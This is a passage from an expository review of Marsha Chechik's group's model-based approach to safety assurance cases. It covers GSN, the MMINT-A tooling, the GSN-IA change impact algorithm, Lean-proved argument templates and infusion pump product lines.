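# Marsha Chechik's model-based approach to building and managing assurance cases

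## Assurance cases and why Chechik's group treats them as models

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has some critical property, such as safety or security. Engineers write assurance cases to persuade others, often a regulator, that an aircraft, a nuclear plant or a medical device is fit for use. An assurance case for safety is usually called a safety case. Marsha Chechik, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, leads a software engineering group that wants to change how engineers store these arguments. The group stores each one as a model, meaning a structured, machine-readable description, and links it to the models engineers already use to design the system. Software can then search the argument, check it and help keep it up to date.

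The practice is much older than the group's work. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Denney and Pai, in *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development*, report that aviation, rail, defense and medical devices followed. Cars are a partial exception, since manufacturers themselves attest that a vehicle meets the applicable standard. More recently, the frontier AI developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks. Feakins and colleagues object that most research on AI safety cases focuses on justifying a finished system at deployment, whereas safety engineers build the argument over the system's whole life.

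Safety engineers usually write an assurance case with system developers, and independent assessors and certification authorities read it. For a long time, these cases were written in ordinary prose. In *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel*, Wei, Kelly and colleagues (2019) explain that prose can be ambiguous, that cross-references interrupt the argument, and that readers may disagree about what the case claims. Diagrams were introduced to address these problems, and the most popular notation for them is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN).

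### A small example in GSN

GSN represents an argument as a tree. A box holds a goal, which is a claim. A parallelogram holds a strategy, the reasoning step that splits a goal into subgoals. A circle holds a solution, the item of evidence that supports a claim. Contexts, assumptions and justifications are attached to the side of goals and strategies to clarify how to read them.

The Toronto group's standard example is a lane management system, which warns drivers who drift and can take over a car's steering and brakes to keep it in its lane. The table shows a fragment of the safety case that Di Sandro, Kokaly and colleagues built for it in *Querying Automotive System Models and Safety Artifacts* (2020).

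| Element | Type | Content | Attached to |
|---|---|---|---|
| G0 | Goal | The system's safety goals are satisfied | (top of the tree) |
| S0 | Strategy | Cover all the safety goals | G0 |
| G1 | Goal | The set of safety goals is complete | S0 |
| G3 | Goal | The driver can always override the system | S0 |
| C1 | Context | The hazard behind G3: the system stops the driver from overriding the steering | G3 |
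| Sn0 | Solution | A hazard study that an expert has reviewed | G1, through a further strategy |

The top goal holds only if every subgoal under the strategy holds. (The full case has a third subgoal here, that the system tells the driver when it fails.) G1 matters because if the engineers overlooked a hazard, they wrote no safety goal for it, and the car can be dangerous even if the rest of the tree is flawless. The only support for G1 is an expert's review.

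Goals in this case also have an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), a risk rating from ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. The ratings run from QM, the lowest, through A, B and C to D. Engineers score each hazard for severity, how often the dangerous situation arises and how hard it is to control, then look up the rating in the standard. The steering hazard has the worst scores for severity and controllability, but the dangerous situation rarely arises, so the hazard is rated B.

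### What a typed model changes

The group's software stores G3 as an object of type "goal", with a field for its ASIL and a fixed list of the things it may connect to, whereas a drawing program stores only a rectangle with text in it. A metamodel, which is itself a model, defines these types and their permitted connections. A program can use it to check whether an argument is well formed.

The group wrote 17 rules for checking the syntax of safety cases in the University of Toronto's *Syntactic Checks for Safety Cases* (2019). Twelve come from the GSN standard, four from ISO 26262 and one from the group. The types alone make seven of the rules impossible to break. For instance, the editor doesn't let users put supporting evidence underneath a solution. To check the other ten, the user right-clicks the diagram and selects "Validate diagram", and the program marks each element that breaks a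 rule with a red cross.

One rule requires every branch to end in evidence. The group writes it in the Object Constraint Language (OCL), a standard language for rules and queries about models, as a condition that at least one element must support each goal and each strategy. A patient reader could check that by eye, but another rule would be harder to check. ISO 26262 lets engineers meet a demanding requirement with two less demanding ones, provided the two are independent. The program collects everything beneath each of the two goals, at every level, and reports an error if the collections overlap, even if they share only one test report that a human reviewer could easily miss in a large case.

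The lane management case passed all 17 checks, but these cover only the form of the argument and apply to one model at a time. They can't show, for example, whether engineers carried out a fault tree analysis (a study of which combinations of failures lead to a hazard) for every hazard rated B or above, because that requires information from outside the safety case.

### MMINT and its extension for assurance

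The group answers questions of that kind using traceability links, which record connections between elements of the system model and elements of the assurance case. In the lane example, one goal claims that the lane-keeping component's turn-off function works correctly. A link connects that goal to the function in the class diagram, the design model that lists the software's parts and their operations.

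The group manages these collections in MMINT, a workbench that runs on the Eclipse development platform. Di Sandro, Salay and colleagues present it in *MMINT* as a graphical tool for manipulating whole models and the mappings between them. Its main screen shows a megamodel, a diagram with models as nodes and their relationships as arrows. For the lane system, the nodes include a class diagram, four sequence diagrams, four state machines and the safety case. A second megamodel holds the types, and users can alter it while the program is running, so they can add a new kind of model without rebuilding the tool.

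MMINT-A is the version of MMINT for safety assurance. It adds a GSN editor, the checks on argument structure, queries across the megamodel, and change impact assessment, which identifies what engineers must revisit in the assurance case after the system changes. It can also split goals using argument steps that the group has proved valid. The University of Toronto group describes MMINT as a research platform that is not intended to become a production tool, and tells users to expect bugs.

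### Putting a question to the case

In *Assurance Case Property Checking with MMINT-A and OCL*, Fung, Kokaly and colleagues (2022) argue that modeling lets safety engineers and assessors use software to answer questions about an assurance case. For example, an assessor could ask which parts of the design are directly connected to goal G5 of the lane case, which claims that a failing system will alert the driver before it shuts off.

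The assessor opens the megamodel, selects G5 in the safety case and picks a ready-made query, `connectedModelElems`, from a menu. The query is a pattern with two blanks, written for Viatra, a search engine for models. G5 fills the first blank. Viatra follows the relationships out of the safety case to find every element that could fill the second, and returns only the class `LMSSystem`, which represents the whole system. A broader version of the query follows chains of links and also returns four elements from the state machines. The same query can start from `LMSSystem` instead, and it then returns nine goals that a change to the class might affect, along with the four state machine elements.

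The answer about G5 is correct but somewhat unhelpful. Neither version returns the classes for the audible and visual alarms, although G5 is about alerting the driver. Those classes are linked to the subgoals beneath G5 and to their evidence, so the assessor has to ask about the subgoals as well. Di Sandro and colleagues acknowledge that their list of links is incomplete, so an empty result may mean that nothing depends on a goal or that nobody recorded the dependency.

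The group tried six such queries in both Viatra and OCL and chose Viatra, citing its shorter queries and its speed on large models. OCL was faster on the four simplest queries, though, by roughly a third of a second each. On the hardest, a search for every element with more than five connections, OCL took 33 seconds and Viatra took 0.6. The researchers caution that they had limited expertise in either language.

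They also turned one sub-clause of ISO 26262, on verifying a hazard analysis, into queries. One finds hazardous events that engineers assigned to driving situations outside the vehicle's intended use, such as an ordinary car crossing open country at high speed. The queries compare records with one another, so they cannot find a hazard that nobody thought of. Di Sandro and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they conclude that such queries allow a company to automate this verification completely.

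The 2020 study does not show how much any of this helps working engineers, and the researchers had not yet run a usability study. General Motors helped fund the work and an industrial partner advised on the hazard ratings, but the requirements for the lane system came from a course project at Michigan State University.

### Chechik's argument from uncertainty

Chechik and colleagues gave a broader reason for the program in 2019. Engineers rarely have complete methods for showing that complex software is safe, they argued, so an assurance case should record what uncertainty remains and how the engineers reduced it to an acceptable level. Some uncertainty comes from vague or incomplete specifications, and some from the environment, as when software assumes that a plane is on the runway because its wheels are turning. Developers add more when they make design choices with too little information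 or trust a verification tool that may itself be faulty. The safety argument can also be wrong. Existing development steps deal with these problems separately, if at all, and the assurance case is the one place where they could all be considered together.

Their main illustration is a pair of arguments about a lane management system. The first argument splits the claim "the system is safe" by subsystem. To accept this step, a reader has to assume that the system is safe if its subsystems are, but the diagram leaves out this assumption. Further down, the argument uses the absence of evidence for other hazards as proof that there are none, without describing any effort to look for them.

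The second version splits the claim by hazard and adds an explicit completeness claim. Write *S* for "the system is safe", *M*₁ and *M*₂ for "the engineers have adequately mitigated hazard 1" and the same for hazard 2, and *C* for "these are the only hazards that could make the system unsafe". The step then has the form

*C* ⇒ ((*M*₁ ∧ *M*₂) ⇒ *S*).

Anyone who accepts *C*, *M*₁ and *M*₂ must accept *S*. After the rewriting, any doubt is about these three claims, which people can examine against evidence, rather than about the reasoning. The rewriting does not make the system safer or *C* more likely to be true. The group later used Lean, a proof assistant, to check reasoning steps of this kind.

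Chechik and colleagues thought the approach should carry over to machine learning, and sketched a case for a neural network that detects pedestrians for a self-driving car. In it, they claim that three error rates stay within set limits: classifying a pedestrian as something else, reporting a pedestrian who is not there, and missing one. Test results support all three claims. But tests are limited evidence of how the detector will behave on the road, so in a second branch they argue that the developers dealt with seven known sources of uncertainty in building it.

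The sketch develops two of the seven difficulties. The first is coverage of the training data, for which it cites census figures on age and ethnicity, a catalog of human postures and an expert's judgment that these kinds of variation are enough. The second is that many different networks can fit the same training data equally well. Developers can check simple properties, such as that the network never labels anything over nine feet tall a pedestrian. They can also train several networks and measure how often they disagree. The paper concedes that methods for verifying neural networks were immature in 2019, and that people cannot inspect a trained network the way they review ordinary code. Its examples show how one might organize an argument, but it does not test whether engineers who organize it that way build safer systems.

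The same work also gives two practical reasons for software support. A small change to a system can undermine a large part of an assurance case that was expensive to write, and the cases for complex systems grow too big for a human assessor to hold in mind.

### Comparable tools

Other groups had reached similar conclusions. In *Weaving an Assurance Case from Design*, Hawkins, Habli and colleagues at the University of York treat the argument as a structured model and connect it to design models through a "weaving model" made up of links. They start from a reusable argument pattern with blanks such as "function" or "component". A program uses the weaving model to find which design model holds the missing information. It then fetches that information and fills in the pattern, creating as many copies of a claim as the design requires. Their worked example is the security argument for an encryption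 controller. The Toronto researchers credit this work and describe a weaving model as a simplified megamodel.

The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel is a standard from the Object Management Group, an industry consortium, and York researchers were among its main contributors. The metamodel can record counter-arguments and link evidence directly to the underlying artifact, neither of which plain GSN supports. Wei and colleagues complain that model-based tools tend to define their own versions of GSN, which makes it hard to move a case between tools. The Toronto group also defined its own version, adding ASILs and validity markers, so the complaint seems to apply to MMINT-A as well.

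NASA's AdvoCATE is probably the tool most similar to the Chechik group's work. It fills in argument patterns automatically, answers queries about an argument and verifies properties of its structure, all on a formal foundation. Denney, Pai and their colleagues have also used it for safety assurance on real unmanned aircraft projects, a kind of practical use that the lane management study lacks.

Other groups therefore also use typed arguments, links to design models and automated queries, and Chechik's group did not invent them. The group's own contribution starts from the megamodel. MMINT handles any type of model and any relationship between models, so the safety case is one node among many in the megamodel, and general operations on collections of models apply to it too. *MMINT-A*, by Fung, Kokaly and colleagues, uses this generality to trace the effects of a design change into the assurance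 case.

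## Automotive safety cases: finding what a design change affects

Whenever engineers fix a bug, add a feature or swap a part for a cheaper one, somebody has to do a change impact assessment of the safety case. *Safety Case Impact Assessment in Automotive Software Systems* (Kokaly, Salay and colleagues, 2017) cites a study suggesting that engineers spend 50 to 100 hours a year on this work, and that effects on source code are easier to find than effects on requirements, specifications and test cases.

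Sahar Kokaly worked on the problem as a doctoral student at McMaster University, with Chechik as co-supervisor. The resulting algorithm, GSN-IA (GSN Impact Assessment), takes a design change and marks every element of the safety case "revise", "recheck" or "reuse". "Revise" means the element's content may need rewriting because it mentions something that changed. "Recheck" means the content can stay, but the claim may no longer be true or the evidence may be stale. "Reuse" means the change does not affect the element. Engineers must recheck any element they revise.

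### Removing a switch from a sliding door

The 2017 paper applies GSN-IA to a car's power sliding door, an example from ISO 26262. When the driver presses a button, a controller powers the actuator that moves the door, but only if the car is going 15 km/h or slower. A separate speed unit sends the car's speed to the controller. A redundant switch on the power line also cuts the power above 15 km/h.

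Suppose the manufacturer removes the redundant switch to save money. The top safety goal, that the actuator must not activate above 15 km/h, stays the same. Six goals support it, and the table lists them in simplified form with their marks from GSN-IA.

| Goal | Claim | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | The speed unit sends the controller an accurate speed | Reuse |
| B2 | The controller does not power the actuator above 15 km/h | Recheck |
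| B3 | The speed unit sends the redundant switch an accurate speed | Revise |
| B4 | The redundant switch is open above 15 km/h | Revise |
| B5 | The actuator works only if the controller powers it and the redundant switch is closed | Revise |
| B6 | The redundant switch is sufficiently independent of the controller | Revise |

B4 describes a switch that the car no longer has, so an engineer has to rewrite or delete it. B2 still makes sense as written, but the controller alone now enforces the speed limit, so someone should confirm that the claim holds.

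### How the algorithm traces a change

GSN-IA needs five inputs: the old system model, the safety case, the traceability links between them, the new system model, and a record of which elements engineers added, deleted or modified. It uses slicers, programs that start from a few elements of a model and collect everything that depends on them. One slicer works on the system model and two on the safety case.

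1. The algorithm discards traceability links that are no longer valid for the new system.
2. The system slicer starts from the changed elements and collects everything in the old and new models that they might affect. For the door it reaches the controller, because the class diagram connects the controller to the redundant switch.
3. The algorithm follows the links from all these elements into the safety case and puts what it finds on a recheck list. B2 gets there through the controller. Elements that link directly to the deleted switch also go on a revise list, which ends up holding B3 to B6 and the evidence for each.
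4. The first safety-case slicer takes a single step outward from each element on the revise list and adds its neighbors to the recheck list. If a context needs revising, for instance, everything that relies on that context needs rechecking.
5. The second safety-case slicer works upward. It adds any goal that has a subgoal or a piece of evidence on the recheck list, and repeats this until there is nothing left to add. In this way the doubt about B2 reaches the top safety goal.
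6. The algorithm marks the elements on the revise list "revise", the others on the recheck list "recheck", and the rest "reuse".

For the door, this produces eight elements to revise (four goals and four solutions) and four to recheck.

The group's 2016 version was more general but less precise. It worked on any argument made of claims, reasoning steps and evidence, and used the same safety-case slicer for both lists. A goal could therefore get a revise mark merely because a goal beneath it had one. GSN-IA gives the upper goal a recheck mark instead, which saves the engineer work.

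The treatment of modified elements is less clear. In the 2017 paper, a goal must be revised if it names a function that engineers have since renamed. But the pseudocode in Kokaly's doctoral thesis, *Managing Assurance Cases in Model Based Software Systems* (2019), which collects this work, builds the revise list from deleted elements only. The Lean version for product lines in Shahin, Kokaly and Chechik's *Towards Certified Analysis of Software Product Line Safety Cases* (2021) does the same. If the change record lists a renamed function as "modified", the goal that names it would then only be marked for a recheck, even though the goal's text is wrong.

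MMINT-A automates GSN-IA as a workflow of 13 operations. It also takes its revise marks from deletions, but it splits "recheck" in two, so an engineer can see whether to recheck an element's content or only whether the claim still has support. The tool shows the results as symbols on the GSN diagram, with one table that counts the marks and another that traces each mark to its cause. On a 22-element version of the door case, its results matched those the researchers had worked out by hand.

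### What the guarantee depends on

Kokaly and colleagues call the method sound, meaning that it flags every safety case element that a change affects, though it may also flag unaffected ones. If *I* is the set of affected elements and *F* is the set of flagged elements, soundness means *I* ⊆ *F*.

Kokaly proves by contradiction that the 2016 version of the algorithm flags every affected element of the safety case. If it missed one, the change must have reached that element in one of three ways. The element may refer to something that changed, in which case a traceability link leads to it. It may refer to a part of the system that the change affects indirectly, which the system slicer finds. Or it may depend on another affected element of the safety case, in which case the safety-case slicer follows that dependency. In all three cases the algorithm would have flagged the element, which contradicts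 the assumption that it was missed.

The proof holds only if every safety case element is linked to every part of the system it names, the system slicer finds every indirect effect, and the record of changes is complete. Kokaly gives the example of one car feature that turns the headlights on in the dark and another that turns them off after the driver has switched off the car. A change to the first could falsify a claim about the second, and the algorithm will identify that effect only if the slicer can detect that the two features interact.

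Missing links are a more common danger. If a missing link keeps the algorithm from reaching an affected element, it marks that element "reuse" without warning. Missing links cause similarly silent errors in the group's queries. Kokaly acknowledges that complete and correct links are not always available in practice and proposes studying ways to discover them automatically.

The door example seems to have this problem. According to the 2017 paper, B1 can be reused because it has no links to system components. But in the thesis, B1's claim names both the speed unit and the controller, and B2 was marked for a recheck because it mentions the controller. With complete links, B1 would presumably be marked for a recheck too. Reusing B1 does no harm here, since removing the switch doesn't make the speed reading any less accurate, but the algorithm allowed it because the links were missing.

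The proof also doesn't cover additions, only deletions and modifications. When engineers add a component, GSN-IA can flag existing claims that the component affects, but it can't detect when the safety case needs a new one. MMINT-A doesn't take additions as input, on the assumption that a new component affects the rest of the system only through the modifications and deletions made to accommodate it.

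In *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2025) partly close this gap for arguments built from templates. A template is a reusable argument step that produces subgoals when engineers fill in a system's details. The analysis applies the template again to the changed system and compares the new subgoals with the old ones. If the template now produces four subgoals and the old argument has three, the step needs revising. The analysis can't do this for steps that engineers wrote by hand, so it marks those steps and everything beneath them for rechecking.

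### Reducing false alarms

A method that flags too much wastes the time it was supposed to save, and the 2017 paper proposes six ways to make GSN-IA more precise. It measures only one of them. The researchers count a revision as two units of work and a recheck as one, and they charge extra for each system name inside a goal that needs revising. The four revised goals in the door case contain 3, 3, 6 and 2 such names, and each of the four solutions counts once, so the cost is

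2 × (4 + 4 + 7 + 3 + 4) + 4 = 48.

The first technique links individual names to the system model instead of whole goals. Only the words "Redundant Switch" in each goal then need attention, and the cost drops to

2 × (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 4) + 4 = 28.

This helps the engineer by narrowing down what to fix inside an element, but the same twelve elements are still marked, so the technique doesn't remove any false alarms.

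Most of the other techniques do remove marks, by giving the algorithm more information. One uses a table of which kinds of change matter to which goals. Suppose the door's state can be "open" or "closed", and a designer adds "stuck". A goal about what happens when the door is open doesn't need rechecking. If its author had written "not closed" instead, the new state would matter, because a stuck door is not closed either. Another technique uses the logic of a strategy. If any one of several subgoals is enough to support a goal, doubt about one of them doesn't threaten the goal while another still holds. A third leaves a goal unmarked when the evidence for it gets stronger, for example when tests now show 100% accuracy and the goal asks for 90%.

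All of these depend on someone supplying correct information. If an expert wrongly records that a goal is insensitive to some kind of change, the algorithm will skip the goal even when such a change affects it, and so miss a real effect rather than raise a false alarm.

The sixth technique tracks the ASIL ratings and reveals the most important consequence of removing the switch. The top goal is rated C. Because the door had two independent safeguards, the engineers could assign a B to the controller's goal, B2, and an A to the switch's goal, B4. Without the switch, B2 has to meet a C by itself. Its existing unit tests satisfy the standard for a B, but a C also requires a back-to-back comparison of the model and the code. An engineer who only confirmed that B2 was still true could easily miss this extra requirement. MMINT-A partly addresses the problem by storing ratings as separate elements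 and flagging them when a split like this one is no longer valid.

### A trial on the lane management system

Kokaly's largest test uses the lane management system from the previous section, whose safety case has 100 elements, counting each ASIL rating as one. She ran MMINT-A on four changes and estimated the work each would leave for an engineer. The estimate uses the same effort values as before, except that it leaves out the one for names.

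| Change | Revise | Recheck | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the audible alarm | 4 | 10 | 18 |
| Modify the path prediction system | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Modify the lane-centering turn-off function | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| Modify the lane-keeping turn-off function | 0 | 28 | 28 |

No element of the safety case links to the path prediction component, so a search of the direct links would find nothing. The system slicer followed connections through the design models and found 20 elements to recheck, more than the 14 affected by deleting the alarm. Some other tools that use traceability links have no slicers, and Kokaly notes that they can't detect these indirect effects.

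She compares these figures with a figure of 100 units for manual assessment, and reports reductions of 72% to 82%. The manual figure is for an engineer who rechecks every element in the case, which Kokaly acknowledges is a worst case. An experienced engineer would surely skip many of the elements.

A more serious problem with using the savings as evidence is that Kokaly linked the safety case to the class diagram by hand and included only the links that were apparent, so the main condition for soundness did not hold. Missing links also inflate the savings, because an element that the algorithm never reaches adds no work. To test the tool, researchers would need engineers to identify independently which elements each change affects, and then count how many of these the tool found and how many others it flagged needlessly. The thesis names both as aims but measures neither. It leaves a study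 on a real system, with an assurance engineer taking part, to future work.

### Using a language model instead of links

The group has since tried an approach that needs no traceability links. Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2024) proposed it in a two-page vision paper, *Supporting Change Impact Assessment with LLMs*, and Viger described how it would work in a May 2025 talk, *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*. An engineer gives a language model background on the assurance case, then describes the update and its purpose. The model lists the elements it identifies as affected, with reasons, and the engineer edits the argument by hand.

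This avoids the need to create and maintain links, which is the most laborious requirement of GSN-IA because many assurance cases are written in ordinary language and some have thousands of elements. A language model can also use the meaning of a claim, so it might connect a goal about "alerting the driver" to the audible alarm even if nobody recorded the connection.

The approach can't guarantee completeness. Viger lists two risks, recommending irrelevant elements and omitting critical ones. The second is much worse because an omission can leave a false safety claim in place, while an irrelevant suggestion only takes up a few minutes of an engineer's time. Viger presents the approach as a complement to other methods.

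The early results are limited. Viger reported that language models were effective in highly constrained updates, such as typographical changes or replacing every instance of one argument pattern with another. The wording of these requests nearly determines the answer. The path prediction change is harder because the affected claims don't mention the component that changed. Viger said that an evaluation on a wider range of updates was under way, but the group does not seem to have published its results.

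The nearest available figures come from other researchers and concern lists of requirements, which have no argument structure to follow. *LLM-Driven Cost-Effective Requirements Change Impact Analysis* (2025) compares five language models and 64 variations of the prompt. On an industrial dataset not used to develop the method, its method found 85.7% of the affected requirements on average, while the analyst had to inspect only 3.0% of the total. That would be good enough for many projects, but missing about one affected requirement in seven would be hard to accept in a safety case without a second method to catch the rest.

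## Infusion pumps: argument templates proved sound in Lean

Change impact assessment assumes that the original safety case is sound. If an engineer forgot a subgoal when writing the case, GSN-IA will trace changes through an argument that never supported its top goal. Chechik's group has therefore worked on checking the reasoning steps with Lean, a tool that checks mathematical proofs. The main example is a family of infusion pumps, medical devices that deliver drugs to patients at a controlled rate.

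### When a strategy is sound

A strategy that splits a goal *g* into subgoals *g*₁ to *gₙ* is sound if

(*g*₁ ∧ … ∧ *gₙ*) ⇒ *g*,

so that *g* must be true whenever all the subgoals are true. The condition concerns only the step between the goals. A strategy can be sound even though one of its subgoals is false, and an unsound strategy can support a goal that happens to be true.

In their 2025 article, Murphy and colleagues prove that the top goal of an assurance case is true if every strategy is sound and every piece of evidence is adequate for the goal it supports. They treat adequacy as a separate judgment. Somebody still has to decide whether a test report or an expert's opinion is good enough, so Lean can check the strategies but usually not the evidence.

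The group plans to find the deductive steps in an assurance case, which are usually implicit, and check only those. Earlier research had found fallacies in real cases and judged manual review an unreliable way to catch them. But Murphy, Chechik and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Deductive Assurance Cases*, call turning a whole case into a proof unrealistic and not even desirable, because people with very different backgrounds have to review the case, and because most of its reasoning is of the form "the evidence suggests that errors are unlikely enough".

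Proving each step from scratch would be slow, and few safety engineers know how to do it. Instead, an expert can prove a template once, and engineers can then use it in many arguments. Each template applies to one kind of goal and sets a condition on the details that the engineer fills in. The template is valid if its subgoals imply the goal whenever those details meet the condition.

### Splitting a claim into cases

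Many safety claims have the form "property *P* holds for everything in the set *S*". The domain decomposition template replaces *S* with smaller sets *X*₁ to *Xₙ* and creates one subgoal for each, that *P* holds for everything in that set. Its condition is

*S* ⊆ *X*₁ ∪ … ∪ *Xₙ*,

which means that every member of *S* belongs to at least one of the smaller sets. The proof is short. Pick any member *x* of *S*. By the condition, *x* belongs to some *Xₖ*, and the subgoal for *Xₖ* then gives *P*(*x*). Since *x* could have been any member, *P* holds for all of *S*.

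Suppose an engineer has to show that a lane-keeping system holds a car in its lane at every speed from 0 to 130 km/h, and splits the claim by speed.

| Subgoal | Speeds covered (km/h) |
|---|---|
| The system works at low speed | 0 to 50 |
| The system works at medium speed | 50 to 90 |
| The system works at high speed | 100 to 130 |

The three ranges leave out the speeds between 90 and 100 km/h, so the condition fails and the argument is unsound. All three subgoals could be true, with excellent test results for each, and the car could still drift out of its lane at 95 km/h. Extending the medium range to 100 fixes the argument. The overlap at 50 is harmless because the engineer just covers that speed twice.

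*PLACIDUS* (Murphy, Viger and colleagues, 2024) prints the inclusion backwards, as *X*₁ ∪ … ∪ *Xₙ* ⊆ *S*. The faulty split above would satisfy that condition, because all three ranges lie between 0 and 130. The 2025 article by Murphy and colleagues gives the correct condition, along with the proof.

The completeness claim *C* in Chechik's 2019 hazard argument serves the same purpose as this condition, but for hazards instead of speeds. A computer can compare ranges of numbers, but experts still need to review *C*, even when the template is valid.

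### Checking a split without writing Lean

Few safety engineers can be expected to learn Lean, so the group connected it to MMINT-A. Murphy and colleagues presented an early version in January 2021. In it, the engineer draws the system as a labelled transition system (a diagram of states with named moves between them), and the software translates the diagram into Lean. The engineer builds the claim and its subclaims from a catalog of about 30 patterns, such as "*P* must happen before *Q*", and fills in the blanks with events from the diagram. A program searches a library of proved rules for a way to derive the claim from the subclaims, and returns a complete or partial proof.

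The group's example is a vending machine, and the claim to prove is that a payment must come before any restart. One rule in the library is that "before" is transitive. If payment must come before serving, and serving before a restart, then payment must come before a restart. Here the engineer splits the property rather than the set, and the group calls this property decomposition.

Another rule shows how Lean can catch the mistake of treating two similar properties as equivalent. "The machine never serves before the payment" implies "a payment must come before serving" only if a payment happens at some point. The first property only restricts runs that include a payment, so a machine that gives away a drink and never takes any money would satisfy it.

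This work grew into ForeMoSt, which appeared online in 2022 and in a journal issue in October 2023. In *The ForeMoSt approach to building valid model-based safety arguments*, Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2023) aim to bridge the gap between the level of detail that Lean needs and the level at which software engineers work. In their case studies, they check and extend arguments from the research literature, develop arguments for systems with large models, and handle different types of model. For simplicity, their Lean version of contracts between components covers only behavior in discrete steps, although OCRA, an existing tool for checking such contracts, can also handle continuous change. The case studies demonstrate the framework's range, but testing whether it reduces engineers' reasoning errors would require comparing engineers who use it with engineers who don't.

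### From one product to a family

Manufacturers often sell a product line, a family of related products that differ in which optional features they include. The pump model in PLACIDUS has six such features:

- monitoring of the pump's own hardware
- support for several drugs
- a check on which drug is loaded
- programmable infusion rates
- a check on the infusion rate
- a visual display

A pump that supports several drugs must have the drug check, and a programmable pump must have the rate check. These two rules cut the 64 possible combinations to 36 valid products. With more features, there can be millions of valid products, too many for anyone to write a separate assurance case for each.

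Engineers can instead keep one model for the whole family and label each element with the products that contain it. For instance, a state that exists only in pumps with the rate check has that feature as its label. To get the model of a single product, engineers choose a combination of features *c* and delete every element whose label doesn't match it. If *x* is the family's model, the product's model is usually written *x*|*c*.

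An analysis written for single products won't work on a labelled model, so researchers "lift" it, which means rewriting it to handle the whole family at once. If *f* is the original analysis, then *F* is a correct lift of it when

*F*(*x*)|*c* = *f*(*x*|*c*)

for every valid combination *c*. Suppose *f* lists the alarm states in one pump's model. *F* then lists all the alarm states in the family, each with its label. For a pump without a display, deleting the entries that don't match must leave exactly the list that *f* would have produced for that pump.

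Shahin and colleagues lifted GSN-IA in this way and proved in Lean that the lifted algorithm gives each product the same marks as the original would. They split the algorithm into small functions and lifted each one, relying on a theorem that a chain of correctly lifted functions is itself correctly lifted. The proof assumes that the slicers have already been lifted correctly. In their example, an engineer changes the visual warning in the lane management system, and the algorithm marks two goals and three pieces of evidence for rechecking. One of those goals and two of those pieces of evidence appear in every product's safety case, but engineers only need to recheck them for cars that have the visual warning. Because the lifted algorithm reproduces the original's results, it also reproduces its errors, and a missing traceability link can hide an effect in many products at once.

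PLACIDUS extends lifting to argument templates. Murphy and colleagues prove in Lean that a valid template, correctly lifted, gives a sound step for every product as long as its condition holds for every product. If one version of the car in the speed example could go 160 km/h and the safety claim covered its full range, the repaired split would be sound for the ordinary cars but not for the faster one, so the engineer couldn't use it for the whole family. The researchers know of only one earlier lifted template, which Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina developed for contracts between components, and describe PLACIDUS as an attempt to generalize it.

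### The argument about pump alarms

For their case study, the Toronto researchers took an existing state machine of a generic infusion pump and labelled its states and transitions with the six features. The top claim is that after an alarm goes off, the pump gives no dose until someone disables the alarm.

The argument starts with a search for the alarms. The lifted version of the Viatra query engine searches the family's model and returns every alarm state with its label. A template builds this search into the assurance case, with subgoals that cover the query, its result and the query engine. If a badly written query misses an alarm, a reviewer can therefore look for the fault under a particular subgoal.

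Next, the software splits the claim by alarm state and copies each label onto the matching subgoal. Some alarms exist in every pump, while the alarm for an unsafe dose rate exists only in pumps with the rate check. Each alarm on the list gets its own set, so the sets cover the whole list, as the group has proved in Lean. An engineer can't repeat the mistake with the missing speeds here unless the query's results are incomplete.

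The researchers then examine the branch for the dose-rate alarm in more detail. They use a model checker, a program that checks whether every possible execution of a model satisfies a formula. Here the formula requires that once the alarm goes off, the pump stays out of its normal infusion state until someone clears the alarm. In a single run, the model checker finds no violations in any product with the rate check. Under the two feature rules, 24 of the 36 products have this check.

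The model checker, FTS2VMC, is only partially lifted. If some products had failed, it would have reported one counterexample without identifying which other products fail and why. A successful result still covers every product, which is sufficient for the argument. The group also proved a version of its theorem for tools of this kind.

The researchers designed this partial case to demonstrate their own method. Even in the dose-rate branch, they have to supply evidence that the formula captures the English claim and that the tools are correct, although they can reuse the evidence about the tools in other branches. The other alarms need the same treatment. The software doesn't verify templates when engineers use them, so experts have to verify them by hand beforehand. The researchers left connecting the product-line tool to the Lean proofs for future work. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge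 that real assurance processes may be harder to formalize than their example, and say the method needs further testing, ideally with assurance engineers in industry.

### A sound argument about the wrong pump

The model checker examined only a diagram of a pump, which may omit ways a real pump can fail. For example, a valve that sticks open could keep delivering a drug after the software has stopped the infusion. If the diagram has no state for a stuck valve, the model checker will not find the problem, even though every step of the argument could still be sound.

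The template in PLACIDUS answers this objection by making the accuracy of the model a subgoal. The full argument is easiest to follow as a chain of sets of possible runs:

*Pump* ⊆ *Model* ⊆ *Formula* ⊆ *Safe*.

Here *Pump* contains everything the real device can do, *Model* contains everything the diagram allows, *Formula* contains every run the formula allows, and *Safe* contains every run that satisfies the English claim. If all three inclusions hold, everything the real pump can do is safe.

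| Inclusion | What engineers must show |
|---|---|
| *Pump* ⊆ *Model* | The diagram represents the real device |
| *Model* ⊆ *Formula* | The model checker found no violations, and its method is sound |
| *Formula* ⊆ *Safe* | The formula correctly expresses the claim |

A template for a whole product line adds the subgoal that the lifted analysis is correct.

This is a reasonable reply, because an assessor can see the assumption about the model and ask for evidence. But Lean only proves that the top claim follows if the model is accurate. Showing that it is accurate requires inspecting and testing the device, as it would without formal methods. When Murphy and colleagues introduce the template with a hypothetical system, they leave this subgoal unsupported.

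The protection is also weaker in the 2025 version by Murphy and colleagues. They state the goal as a claim about the model itself, so their model-checking template covers only the last two inclusions. Their assurance plan still requires engineers to validate the models, but the template no longer creates a subgoal for this validation.

### Adding a feature to the pumps

The 2025 article also tests what happens when the product line changes. It starts with a revised model that has five features and 20 valid products. The researchers then add programmable infusion, which brings five new states, including an alarm for unsafe settings, and 35 new transitions. They also let users review past infusions on the visual display, which adds three states and six transitions. (They count 25 valid products after the change, but the feature rule they print allows only 13.)

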